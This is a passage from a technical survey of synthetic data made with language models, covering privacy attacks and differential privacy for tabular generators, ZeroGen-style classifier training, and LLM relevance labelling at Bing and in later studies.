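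The attack also worked better when more data was released. When the researchers had REaLTabFormer generate ten times as many rows as it was trained on, the attack's AUC rose by up to 0.20 compared with a release the size of the training set. Each extra row is another chance to reproduce something memorised. Because extra rows are so easy to generate, a data owner can easily overlook this risk.

### An average and a single person

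GReaT's AUC of 0.53 sounds harmless. However, an attack that always picked out 6% of the people in the training data, and was no better than guessing for the other 94%, would have the same AUC:

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53

This doesn't seem to have happened with GReaT. When Ward and colleagues set the threshold to allow false alarms on 10% of the unseen records, the attack flagged 9% to 12% of the training records, depending on the dataset, so few if any of them stood out. The average alone couldn't have shown this. However, the researchers tested at most 1,000 training records per dataset.

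Other attacks find leaks that this one misses. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with similar data and plenty of computing power. The attacker trains 1,000 copies of the generator, half of them with the target's record, to learn how that record changes the output. The researchers tried this on all 1,000 people in a training set drawn from Adult Income, the census dataset, using a generator based on a Bayesian network, a much older kind of model. Every generated dataset passed the distance checks, but the attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54.

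CTGAN revealed whether one person was in its training data, although it had looked safe in the edit-distance audit. Only one record in Adult Income gives the native country as "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the generated datasets when the record was in CTGAN's training data and in none when it wasn't, so anyone who sees it in the output can conclude that this person was in the data. Distance checks miss this because a single column has little effect on the total distance, and the generated rows with that value weren't the closest ones to the real record.

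Average attack performance near chance is thus good evidence that a generator isn't copying most of its training data in a way the attack can detect, but it gives little assurance that unusual records are protected.

### Disturbing the digits

Ward and colleagues tried two ways to break up copied digits. One changes some digits at random after the rows are generated, more often in large values. This weakened the attack but damaged the data. In a column where every value is close to 300, changing the first digit of 301 can turn it into 901.

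The other method works during generation. At each step, it rescales the model's raw token scores to run from 0 to 1, raises them to the power 1/*t*, and converts them back. With *t* = 2, a token at 0.25 moves up to 0.5 while the top token stays at 1, so the model picks less likely digits more often, much as it would at a higher temperature.

On REaLTabFormer's rows, this lowered the attack's AUC from as much as 0.79 to about 0.55. Fidelity barely fell by one measure, but models trained on the rows made somewhat larger errors. The drop in AUC is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers kept raising *t* until the AUC fell below their chosen limit. They acknowledge that a different attack, or an attacker who knows about the defence, might still succeed.

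### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing which attack someone will use. It limits how much one person's record can change the output. Take two tables, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A generator *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

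and the same holds with the tables swapped. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone is in the data can become at most 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 10, the limit is 99.995%, which is hardly a limit at all.

CTGAN's behaviour with the Dutch record breaks this rule. The telltale value appeared 92% of the time when the record was included and never when it was left out. Since *e*^ε times zero is zero, no value of ε would allow that. To satisfy the rule, δ would have to be about 0.92, while a typical choice for 1,000 records is around 0.0001.

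Developers usually fine-tune a language model with differential privacy by capping each record's influence on every weight update and adding random noise. Ward and colleagues tested GPT-2 after it was trained this way with the method from *DP-2Stage* (2024), at an ε of 10, which is a weak formal guarantee. The attack's AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The AUC of classifiers trained on the generated rows also fell to 0.50, so the data had lost nearly all its value for prediction.

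Newer models can do better. In *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026), Rosenblatt, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on the vital signs of 102,864 hospital patients. They treated each patient's whole history as one record, so the privacy guarantee covers the patient and not just a single reading.

The researchers mainly compared their method with AIM, a leading method that doesn't use a language model. AIM counts how often values occur in a few columns at a time, adds noise to the counts, and builds a table to match the noisy counts. With ε at 2, the error in how readings change from one to the next was 0.39 for the four-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.74 for AIM. The error for a sample of real histories was 0.016, so a large gap remains. They measured fidelity and didn't test whether the generated histories could train a useful predictor.

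The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning. If the records were already in the pretraining data, adding noise later can't remove their influence on the model. Rosenblatt and colleagues therefore also tested on requests to New York's city services made after Gemma 3's training cutoff.

Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026) write in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* that language models still lag behind methods based on noisy counts for ordinary tables with one row per person. Their method, Tab-PE, uses no language model and counts votes for whole rows instead of values in a few columns. It starts with random rows, and each real record counts as a vote for the generated row nearest to it. Tab-PE then adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the rows with the most votes, makes small random changes to them and repeats the process.

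Tab-PE is designed for data in which the answer depends on many columns at once. On one such dataset, with ε set to 1, a classifier trained on its rows was right 49% of the time, compared with 40% for the best competing method and 81% for real data. On simpler datasets such as Adult Income, Tab-PE came within about one percentage point of AIM. Strong privacy can still greatly reduce accuracy, and Tran and colleagues warn that loose settings may leak information despite the guarantee.

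Prompting needs a different solution, because there is no training to add noise to. *PriTabICL* (Shah, Bramblett and colleagues, 2026) first generates differentially private rows with an existing method, then puts them in the prompt as examples. Anything computed from differentially private output, without going back to the real data, keeps the same guarantee, so the model can answer any number of questions with no further loss of privacy. The paper uses the model to predict labels, such as whether a patient is at risk of diabetes, but the guarantee would also cover new rows generated from those examples.

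Keeping real records out of the prompt does not guarantee privacy. In TabSSD, a method by Li and colleagues, a language model writes a program that generates the rows. The model receives only a summary of decision trees, but those trees come from the real records, and the program uses the records when it runs on the owner's computer. It could therefore print a value that only one person has. Li and colleagues assessed privacy with the distance to the closest record and an estimate of re-identification risk, and left formal guarantees to future work.

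## Training text classifiers on generated examples: ZeroGen and its successors

A generator needs at least a few real rows to imitate a table, but a developer who wants a text classifier may have only the names of the categories. *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) showed that those names can be enough. A language model writes texts for each category, and a far smaller model learns to classify from them.

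### From a label to a dataset

For film reviews, a program first picks a label at random, say "positive", and inserts it into this prompt:

*The movie review in positive sentiment is: "*

The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the model writes a review and then closes the quotation. Two results were "A deep and meaningful movie." and "Good film!!!" The program stores each one with the label "positive" and continues until it has 200,000 examples. The researchers set aside 10% of these to choose between versions of the classifier, because the method doesn't allow real reviews to be used for this.

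The generators were three sizes of GPT-2, with 117 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The classifiers were DistilBERT, a pretrained model with 66 million parameters, and an LSTM with about 7 million and no pretraining. For comparison, GPT-2 classified the real reviews directly, based on whether "positive" or "negative" made the same sentence more probable.

The table shows the results with the largest GPT-2. IMDb and SST-2 contain film reviews. In QNLI, the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another. In SQuAD and AdversarialQA, it has to find the answer to a question in a passage, and the table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

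| Dataset | GPT-2 directly | DistilBERT, generated data | DistilBERT, human data | LSTM, generated data | LSTM, human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 80.6 | 84.3 | 87.2 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| SST-2 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 89.7 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| QNLI | 60.6 | 71.2 | 88.1 | 52.3 | 69.0 |
| RTE | 57.0 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 58.9 | 54.9 |
| SQuAD | 4.6 | 25.5 | 76.3 | 12.4 | 41.9 |
| AdversarialQA | 2.1 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

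On IMDb, DistilBERT trained on generated reviews did better than the model that wrote them, which is more than 20 times as large. Across three generators and six datasets, it beat prompting the generator directly in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on human data instead raised the score by only three points on IMDb, but by 17 on QNLI and 51 on SQuAD. QNLI and SQuAD need pairs of texts that fit together, which are harder to write than a review with the right sentiment.

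The LSTM on SST-2 and both classifiers on RTE did better when trained on generated data than on human data. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of generated data, since SST-2 has only about 6,900 human examples and RTE about 2,500. The RTE scores mean little, though, because guessing would be right about half the time.

The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. Changing it to "The positive movie review is" lowered accuracy on IMDb by about four points for classifiers trained on the generated data and by 13 points for direct prompting. A larger generator didn't necessarily help. With the same prompt, DistilBERT reached 80.0% on IMDb when trained on data from OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, which was four points lower than when it was trained on data from GPT-2. You need real data to tell which prompt or generator is better, as with the simulated players in the hotel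 game.

*Generating Training Data with Language Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presented a parallel method, SuperGen. Its generator, CTRL, had 1.63 billion parameters, and its classifier had 367 million. SuperGen also added a selection step. According to *Generate then Refine* (2024), it generates ten times as many texts as it needs and keeps the 10% with the highest average probability per token, using a geometric mean so that long texts are not at a disadvantage. Selection raised the average score over seven tasks from 65.1 to 69.4. But the most probable texts also tend to be the least unusual, which can make the classifier worse.

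### Correct labels or varied texts

Ye and colleagues tested several ways of choosing each token. Always taking the most probable one gives repetitive text, and the reviews then differ only if the prompts do, for instance by naming different films. Drawing at random from the 40 most probable tokens gives more variety. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. Four experts checked 100 reviews from each method, counting a review as correct if it was a film review and fitted its label.

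| Source of the reviews | Judged correct | DistilBERT's accuracy on IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 91% | 74.4% |
| Random draw from the top 40 | 72% | 83.7% |
| Nucleus sampling | 81% | 83.4% |
| Human reviewers | 92% | 87.2% |

The classifier trained on correct but repetitive reviews scored nine points lower than one trained on varied reviews, more than a quarter of which were faulty. Later work has tried to get both correctness and variety, either by generating varied texts and then dealing with the faulty ones, or by asking for variety in the prompt.

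### Learning which examples to trust

Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* that an LSTM trained on ZeroGen's film reviews soon got worse at classifying real ones, while its accuracy on the training data kept rising. It was memorising mistakes in the generated data, such as the label "negative" on a review that began "The film does a great job of capturing the fear".

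Their repair, SunGen, gives each generated example a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and learns the weights by optimising at two levels:

*w*\* = argmin over *w* of *L*(θ(*w*)), where θ(*w*) = argmin over θ of (1/*N*) Σ *wᵢ* ℓ(θ; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

"Argmin" means the value that minimizes what follows. The right-hand part is ordinary training, except that each example counts in proportion to its weight. It finds the classifier θ with the smallest total weighted penalty ℓ on *N* generated texts *xᵢ* with labels *yᵢ*. The left-hand part measures that classifier's loss *L* on a second set of generated examples and adjusts the weights to lower it. A mislabelled review makes the classifier worse on the second set, so the review's weight falls. SunGen starts with every weight at 0.5 and alternates between the two levels 50 times.

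The second set contains wrong labels too, which is why *L* uses a different penalty. Suppose there are two labels, a fifth of them are wrong at random, and the classifier gives the true label a probability of *p*. The usual logarithmic penalty is lowest on average when *p* is 0.8, which means that the classifier imitates the error rate. SunGen's penalty is instead proportional to one minus the probability given to the stated label. Its average is

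0.8 × (1 − *p*) + 0.2 × *p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

which is lowest when *p* is 1, just as it would be with perfect labels. The argument needs most labels to be right. A generator's mistakes probably aren't random, so in practice it holds only roughly.

With GPT-2 as the generator, SunGen raised the LSTM's average accuracy over eight classification tasks from 74.4% to 81.6% and DistilBERT's from 83.2% to 86.0%. The same models trained on human data reached 86.9% and 92.3%. On IMDb, 20,000 examples chosen by weight trained a better LSTM than a million unfiltered ones. A strong classifier trained on human reviews agreed with under 5% of the labels on the 10,000 lowest-weighted IMDb reviews, so SunGen had correctly given low weights to mislabelled reviews. On product and restaurant reviews, however, the selected examples had slightly more doubtful labels than the unselected ones. Gao and colleagues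 suggest that the easiest reviews to label are often redundant, and that SunGen gives more weight to harder, more informative ones.

Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. The LSTM trained on plain ZeroGen data scored 71.5% on IMDb in their experiments, against 79.8% in the original paper. The gap is larger in *UniGen* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024), where DistilBERT scored 69.1% instead of 84.3%. Because results differ this much between laboratories, a method's improvement is meaningful only when the same group has run both the method and the baseline.

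### Asking for variety

GPT-3.5, which was available as a generator by 2023, follows instructions much better than GPT-2, but its output often returns to the same subjects. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) prompted it for *New York Times* stories on each of 26 topics. For the topic "federal budget", a simple prompt repeatedly produced stories that opened in Washington. By a classifier's estimate, 68% of all the stories were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa.

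Their method, AttrPrompt, adds requirements to the prompt. Shortened, the two versions look like this:

- **Simple:** Suppose you are a news writer. Please generate a federal budget news in NYT.
- **With attributes:** The same, but focus on defence spending, write 30 to 80 words, use the style of investigative journalism, and set the story in Asia.

A program drew the attributes at random for each request. Six continents, five styles, two lengths and ten subtopics gave 600 combinations per topic. GPT-3.5 proposed the attributes and a person chose among them. GPT-3.5 also helped remove ambiguous subtopics, such as the effect of tariffs on manufacturers, which could belong under "economy" or "international business".

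For each dataset, the researchers generated as many texts as there were human-written ones, trained a BERT classifier on the generated texts, and measured its accuracy on real texts. They also had GPT-3.5 classify the real texts directly.

| Dataset | Topics | GPT-3.5 directly | Simple prompt | With attributes | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 26 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
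| Amazon reviews | 23 | 59.6 | 57.3 | 66.1 | 82.2 |
| Reddit | 45 | 67.0 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 84.2 |
| StackExchange | 50 | 44.7 | 42.9 | 49.0 | 67.6 |

Adding attributes to the prompt improved results by six to ten points, and 5% of the budget was then enough to match the simple prompt. Raising the temperature didn't have the same effect, probably because less predictable wording doesn't reliably change attributes such as a story's location.

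Real *New York Times* stories are also mostly about North America, so AttrPrompt's almost even spread over the continents matched them less closely. The improvement seems to come instead from showing the classifier each topic in many settings, so that it can't rely on the setting to identify the topic. Both generated sets still had a much less varied vocabulary, with about 21,000 different words each, compared with 70,800 in the real news stories.

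Yu and colleagues also tried SunGen on their data. It raised accuracy on the news stories by less than half a point and lowered it on the Amazon reviews. GPT-3.5 probably makes fewer labelling mistakes than GPT-2, which leaves less for SunGen to repair, and a lack of variety does more damage when there are dozens of classes.

### Where generated texts fail

In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) suspected that generated texts make poor training data for subjective tasks. They ranked ten classification tasks by asking 54 crowd workers which task in a pair was more objective. GPT-3.5 wrote 3,000 texts per label, either from instructions alone or with a few real texts in each prompt. The table gives BERT's results on some of the tasks, from most objective to most subjective. Macro-F1 scores each class on both missed cases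 and false alarms, then averages the scores across classes, with a maximum of 100.

| Task | Human data | Generated from instructions | Generated with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Spam messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Emotions in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

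With instructions alone, the loss averaged 27.4 points on the six most subjective tasks and 5.5 on the other four. Adding real examples reduced the loss on the subjective tasks to about 11 points, but the researchers drew those examples from a tenth of the human training data, which a developer starting without data wouldn't have. On irony, the data generated with examples was better than the human data. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may write irony for social media as creatively as people do.

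They attribute the general pattern to subjectivity. Generated texts were less varied than real ones, particularly for subjective tasks. Within most tasks, classifiers trained on generated texts also did worse on texts whose labels people disagreed about, though this was partly true of classifiers trained on human data too.

Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation. The crowd workers who labelled the humour texts agreed barely more often than chance would predict, yet a classifier trained on human data scored 97. It must have learned something more regular than the workers' judgments of humour, perhaps differences in style between the sources of the jokes and the serious texts. The sarcasm data also consists of headlines from a few selected publications. A generator given only the word "humorous" can't reproduce such patterns, but it can copy them from examples, which would explain the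 jump from 56 to 87. If so, the generator fails partly because it lacks information about how a particular dataset was put together, and a newer generator would have the same problem.

### Can a small model beat the one that taught it?

ZeroGen's classifiers often did better than GPT-2, but GPT-2 is a poor classifier. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* with a much stronger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They tested classification by sentiment (two labels), topic (seven labels) and intent (ten kinds of request to a voice assistant) in eleven languages, from English and German to Welsh and Telugu. They also tested sarcasm detection, but only in English.

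Llama generated up to 200 texts per label, with ten human examples in the prompt, and then checked its output for faults such as text in the wrong language. The researchers used the texts to fine-tune XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model of roughly half a billion parameters. They also gave the texts to three small chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, either as examples in the prompt or as training data.

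Averaged over the three multilingual tasks, 50 generated texts were enough for the small models to overtake Llama 70B, although fine-tuning in English and German needed 100 to 150 to do so reliably. With all the texts, the fine-tuned model led by about 13 percentage points in the languages with the least training data and by 5 or 6 in English and German. These averages hide large differences between tasks:

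- On intent, every small model that used the generated texts beat Llama 70B, sometimes with only ten of them. The lead reached 40 points in the smallest languages.
- On topic, the lead was at most about five points, and there was none in English and German.
- On sentiment, the fine-tuned model never overtook Llama 70B. In English and German it stayed five points behind.
- On English sarcasm, the fine-tuned model led by 12 points of macro-F1.

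Leads of 40, 5 and 0 points would average 15, so intent alone accounts for nearly all of the 13-point advantage.

Pecher and colleagues conclude that large models are better used as generators than as classifiers, especially for languages and tasks that are rare in their pretraining data. The results across languages fit this conclusion, but the comparison was unequal. Llama 70B received human examples and a description of each label when generating texts, but only a list of label names, such as "audio volume down", when classifying. The prompt for intent classification also asked it to determine the "topic" of the sentence. The small models learned indirectly from the human examples, through the generated texts.

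Another of their results supports this objection. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the generator, led by 15 points in the smallest languages when its prompt included generated examples, usually two per label. That was a larger lead than fine-tuning achieved, and it required no training. If a few examples help an 8-billion-parameter model that much, they would probably help the 70-billion-parameter one too, but the researchers tested it only without examples. They show that ten human examples and a generator can produce a good small classifier, but not that writing texts brings out knowledge that the large model can't use when it classifies. Llama 3 also dates from 2024, and a current model may need less help with the intents.

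Fine-tuning worked equally well on human and generated examples up to about 100 examples, but human examples were better in larger quantities. With 400, they gave results up to ten points higher in the smaller languages and five in English and German. Training on generated texts also failed more often, with some runs ending below chance. The researchers did nothing to encourage variety in the generated texts, so specifying attributes in the prompt might narrow the gap.

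### Choosing the examples to imitate

The choice of examples matters if a generator copies them. In *AutoGeTS*, Xue, Jin and colleagues (2025) worked with 39,100 messages to a company's support desk in 15 categories, the smallest of which had only 180 messages. Their program picks some real messages from one category, has GPT-3.5 write more like them, adds the generated messages to the real training data, then retrains and tests the classifier. It repeats this with other examples and keeps the best set.

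They compared three ways of searching. The first scans a map of the messages square by square, the second searches promising squares in more detail, and the third combines and mutates successful sets of examples, as in a genetic algorithm. None was best for every category. The rare categories gained most. In the smallest, the share of messages that the classifier recognised rose from 33% to about 44%. The overall F1 score never rose by more than 1%, and gains in some categories came with losses in others. One set of examples for the smallest category reduced recall in another rare category by 9%. Careful selection of examples is therefore mainly useful for improving a weak category, and it takes a lot of computation because each attempt requires generating new texts and retraining the classifier.

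### Too easy to learn from

Generated texts also behave differently while a classifier is learning from them. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) recorded the probability a classifier gave each example's label during training. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, as in the filter that Seedat and colleagues used on table rows. Its variability is their standard deviation, so probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 after three passes through the data give a variability of 0.24. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability.

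On sentiment and emotion, texts from most of the open models tested were easier to learn than human ones but less useful as training data. On SST-5, which grades sentences from film reviews from very negative to very positive, classifiers trained on texts from four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters labelled 38% to 43% of real sentences correctly, compared with 58% for classifiers trained on human data and 20% for guessing. A model asked for a mildly negative review probably writes a clear example of one, while real reviewers mix praise and complaint. The easiest third of the human texts still made good training data, which was generally not true of the easiest third of the generated texts.

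More elaborate prompts had no consistent effect on these measurements, even when they included difficult human examples and asked for ambiguous texts. Lago and colleagues also had to discard many near-duplicates, and often generated 3 to 25 times as many examples as the human dataset contained. In *Generate then Refine*, generated requests to a bank were also often longer than real ones like "please freeze my account".

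### When is it worth generating data?

Instead of training a classifier on generated examples, a developer can have the large model classify every text. Either method can be more accurate. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the classifier trained on data from attributed prompts scored seven points higher than GPT-3.5 on news and four points lower on Reddit. A developer can compare the two methods on a few hundred real texts with human labels, which are needed for testing anyway. If the methods are about equally accurate, the developer can choose the cheaper one.

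Generating data has a fixed cost, after which the small classifier runs for very little. Direct prompting costs the same for every text. The break-even point is

number of texts = fixed cost ÷ (price of direct prompting per text − running cost of the classifier per text)

At 2023 prices, Yu and colleagues paid $1.05 per thousand generated news stories, or $9.45 for the 9,000 they needed. Classifying articles directly with the language model cost $5.44 per thousand, because the model had to process whole articles. Ignoring other costs, generation would pay for itself after about 1,700 articles.

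But somebody has to choose the attributes, check the output and train the classifier. If this work costs $1,000 and the classifier costs five cents per thousand articles to run, the classifier becomes cheaper than direct prompting after about 187,000 articles. If the price of the large model falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, the break-even point rises to about two million articles. At 500 articles a day, it would take about eleven years to reach that point, compared with one year at the original price. Cheaper models favour direct prompting, even though they also make generation cheaper, because most of the fixed cost is labour.

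The calculation also holds only if the task stays the same. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, DistilBERT classified 78% of restaurant reviews correctly after training on generated restaurant reviews, but only 73% after training on generated film reviews. The same word can even signal opposite opinions in different domains, since a long wait is bad in a restaurant and a long battery life is good in a laptop. A company that adds a category or a new kind of product may have to pay most of the fixed cost again, while a user of the large model only has to edit the prompt. A company with plenty of real but unlabelled texts may not need generated ones, since the large model can label the real texts instead.

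## Language models as annotators: relevance labels at Bing and later tests

Microsoft has used labels from a language model since late 2022 to measure the quality of its search engine, Bing.

A relevance label records how useful a web page is for a particular search. For the search "hubble telescope achievements", a page about the telescope's discoveries might get a 2, a general history of space travel a 1, and a page about binoculars a 0. Search companies use these labels to train the ranking program and to compare two versions of an engine by checking which one puts the pages with the highest labels nearer the top.

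The best person to label a page is the one who did the search, but few searchers will do this, so companies pay other people to guess what the searcher wanted. Google gives its raters more than 170 pages of guidelines. Some of the raters' mistakes are systematic, so hiring more raters like them won't help. For example, they may not realise that people who type a company's name usually want its home page.

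*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bing had GPT-4 guess what searchers would find relevant instead. Microsoft collected a limited set of labels from real searchers, then chose the prompt whose labels best matched them.

### The prompt

Bing's prompts are private, so the researchers demonstrated the method on TREC-Robust, a public test collection from 2004 with 250 search topics. The trained assessors who wrote the topics also labelled the documents, so they knew what each search meant. GPT-4 could not recite these labels from memory with any accuracy. The researchers drew 3,000 topic-document pairs, 1,000 for each of the assessors' labels (highly relevant, relevant and not relevant).

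Every prompt contained the query, the document, a scale from 0 to 2 and an instruction to imagine writing a report on the topic. The model was to give a document a 1 if any of it would be useful in the report, and a 2 if it was mainly about the topic or contained vital information. The researchers could add five optional parts, such as a fuller description of what the searcher wanted.

### Cohen's kappa

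To compare GPT-4's labels with the assessors', Thomas and colleagues merged "relevant" and "highly relevant" and calculated Cohen's kappa. It measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators check 100 comments for hate speech and agree on 90 of them. Each calls 90 comments negative and 10 positive. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "negative" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "positive" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then

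(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If each had called half the comments negative, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

The lower figure reflects a real weakness. Each annotator found ten hateful comments, but only five were the same comments. The rest of their agreement was on comments that neither found hateful. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), a check on yes-or-no judgments found 95% agreement but a kappa of only 0.54, partly because most items were negative.

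### How much the wording matters

Switching the five optional parts on and off gave 32 prompts. Their kappa against the TREC assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64.

| Optional part | What it adds | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| Description | A sentence on what the searcher wanted | +0.01 |
| Narrative | Which documents count, such as science but not repairs | +0.06 |
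| Aspects | Separate scores for topic and trustworthiness before the final score | +0.21 |
| Several judges | Scores from five imaginary raters | −0.13 |

The researchers then paraphrased the best prompt 42 times without changing its design. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. One of the best versions replaced phrases like "highly relevant, very helpful for this query" with "great match", and no one could have predicted the improvement from reading it. For comparison, two groups of trained assessors had a kappa of 0.52 in an older study of similar documents. Wording alone could therefore make GPT-4 look slightly worse or much better than a second human assessor.

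A set of trusted labels makes this manageable. Thomas and colleagues randomly split the 3,000 pairs in half 1,000 times, each time picking the prompt paraphrase that did best on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen paraphrase beat the original prompt 989 times.

The scores also depend on the mix of documents. With the original version of the best prompt, the assessors agreed with 94% of GPT-4's "relevant" labels. But two thirds of the sample was relevant, compared with about 6% of the full collection. If GPT-4 had the same error rates on the full collection, it would label about a tenth of the irrelevant documents "relevant". Because most documents there are irrelevant, only about a third of its "relevant" labels would be right, and kappa would fall from 0.64 to about 0.4.

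Errors on single documents matter less if they cancel out when someone compares whole search engines. The researchers ranked 110 sets of search results, once with human labels and once with GPT-4's, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on how they scored the results, and the top three were always the same. A tau of 0.86 means that 93% of pairs were in the same order. An earlier study had found a tau of 0.94 between rankings based on different human assessors. GPT-4's labels were much less reliable for finding the searches on which an engine did worst, with a tau of 0.42 to 0.44.

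### Accuracy and cost at Bing

Bing tested labellers against searchers' own judgments. Employees, contractors and members of the public marked results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad, usually at or near the time of the search. This gave about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, in about ten languages. A labeller was right about a pair if it gave the better result a higher score.

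| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost | Relative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 | 1/15 |
| Employees | +24% | 8 | 1/100 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 |

The employees in the table were mostly scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality, but they were labelling other people's searches. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate at 1/160 of the cost. When Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranking program on GPT-4's labels, relevance improved as much as it normally does in about six months.

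Trained assessors still relabelled a sample every week, and specialists investigated any change in how often the assessors disagreed with the model. The specialists sided with the model about as often as with the assessors.

### When the search engine uses the same model

*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) points out that a model that is good at labelling pages by relevance, as GPT-4 is, could also rank them. If a search engine sorts its results with the same model that later grades them, it will get an excellent grade whatever its users think. One team in a TREC evaluation deliberately submitted results sorted this way. The paper argues that a tau of 0.86 between human and model rankings therefore doesn't show that the model can replace human assessors. Thomas and colleagues also acknowledged the risk, but found no sign of it in their data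 in 2023.

Website owners can also exploit the labeller. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) cites work showing that adding a query's words to a document can make a model more likely to label it relevant. It also cites studies that found models generally too generous, whereas GPT-4 had been too strict with the TREC documents.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that model labels rank search engines well on average. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large comparison that used UMBRELA, an open reproduction of the Bing method. UMBRELA's labels ranked whole systems much as human labels did, but the rankings for individual topics were less close. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of specialised documents in Brazilian Portuguese, found model labels adequate for measures that reward putting relevant documents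 near the top, but not for the share of relevant documents among the first ten. Thomas and colleagues had found that share to be the most consistent measure for ranking systems, so a result from one collection may not hold for another.

### ChatGPT and crowd workers

The best-known early comparison outside search is *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). It used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate posts. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, what its topic was, and whether it supported repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, received the same instructions as workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace.

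ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the workers' on average, and each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the workers' price. Accuracy here means agreement with trained political science students on texts that two of them had labeled the same way. The study therefore left out the texts the students found hardest, and it couldn't show that ChatGPT was better than they were. On tweets from 2023, ChatGPT correctly judged whether a tweet concerned content moderation only 59% of the time, partly because the instructions gave no examples of tweets about suspended users.

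Gilardi and colleagues also measured consistency and found that two crowd workers gave the same label 56% of the time, two trained students 79%, and two runs of ChatGPT 91%, or 97% at a low temperature. ChatGPT's high agreement is only weak evidence of quality, because a model can make the same mistake in both runs.

### Cheap models in 2025 and 2026

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 inexpensive models on ContentBench, a set of 1,000 invented social media posts about academic papers. The models had to label each post as sincere praise, serious criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a description of a standard procedure.

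The ten best models gave the right label 97% to nearly 100% of the time, and could label 50,000 posts for $1 to about $5. GPT-3.5, the model in Gilardi's study, was right 80% of the time on the half of the posts that was balanced across the five labels. Sarcastic posts were the main difficulty. In that half, the average model recognised 52% of them and at least 93% of every other kind. One post praised a study's "exceptional" robustness because its result held in every analysis, "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". Only 12 of the 59 models identified this as criticism. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised 4% of an extra set of 500 difficult sarcastic posts.

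GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post entered the test only if these two and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. That label became the correct answer, and Haman checked every one by hand. Requiring the models to agree removed nearly all the borderline cases, so the test shows that cheap models can match expensive ones when the answer is clear. The four highest scores went to Google models, which may have had an advantage because a Google model wrote half the posts and helped choose the labels.

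### Texts that divide people

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no labelling task, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or contains moral rhetoric, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three authors, all PhD students, labelled the texts separately, without discussion. Thirteen language models, from the 2024 model Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, labelled the same texts using the same written rules. The study did not treat any person's or model's labels as the correct answers.

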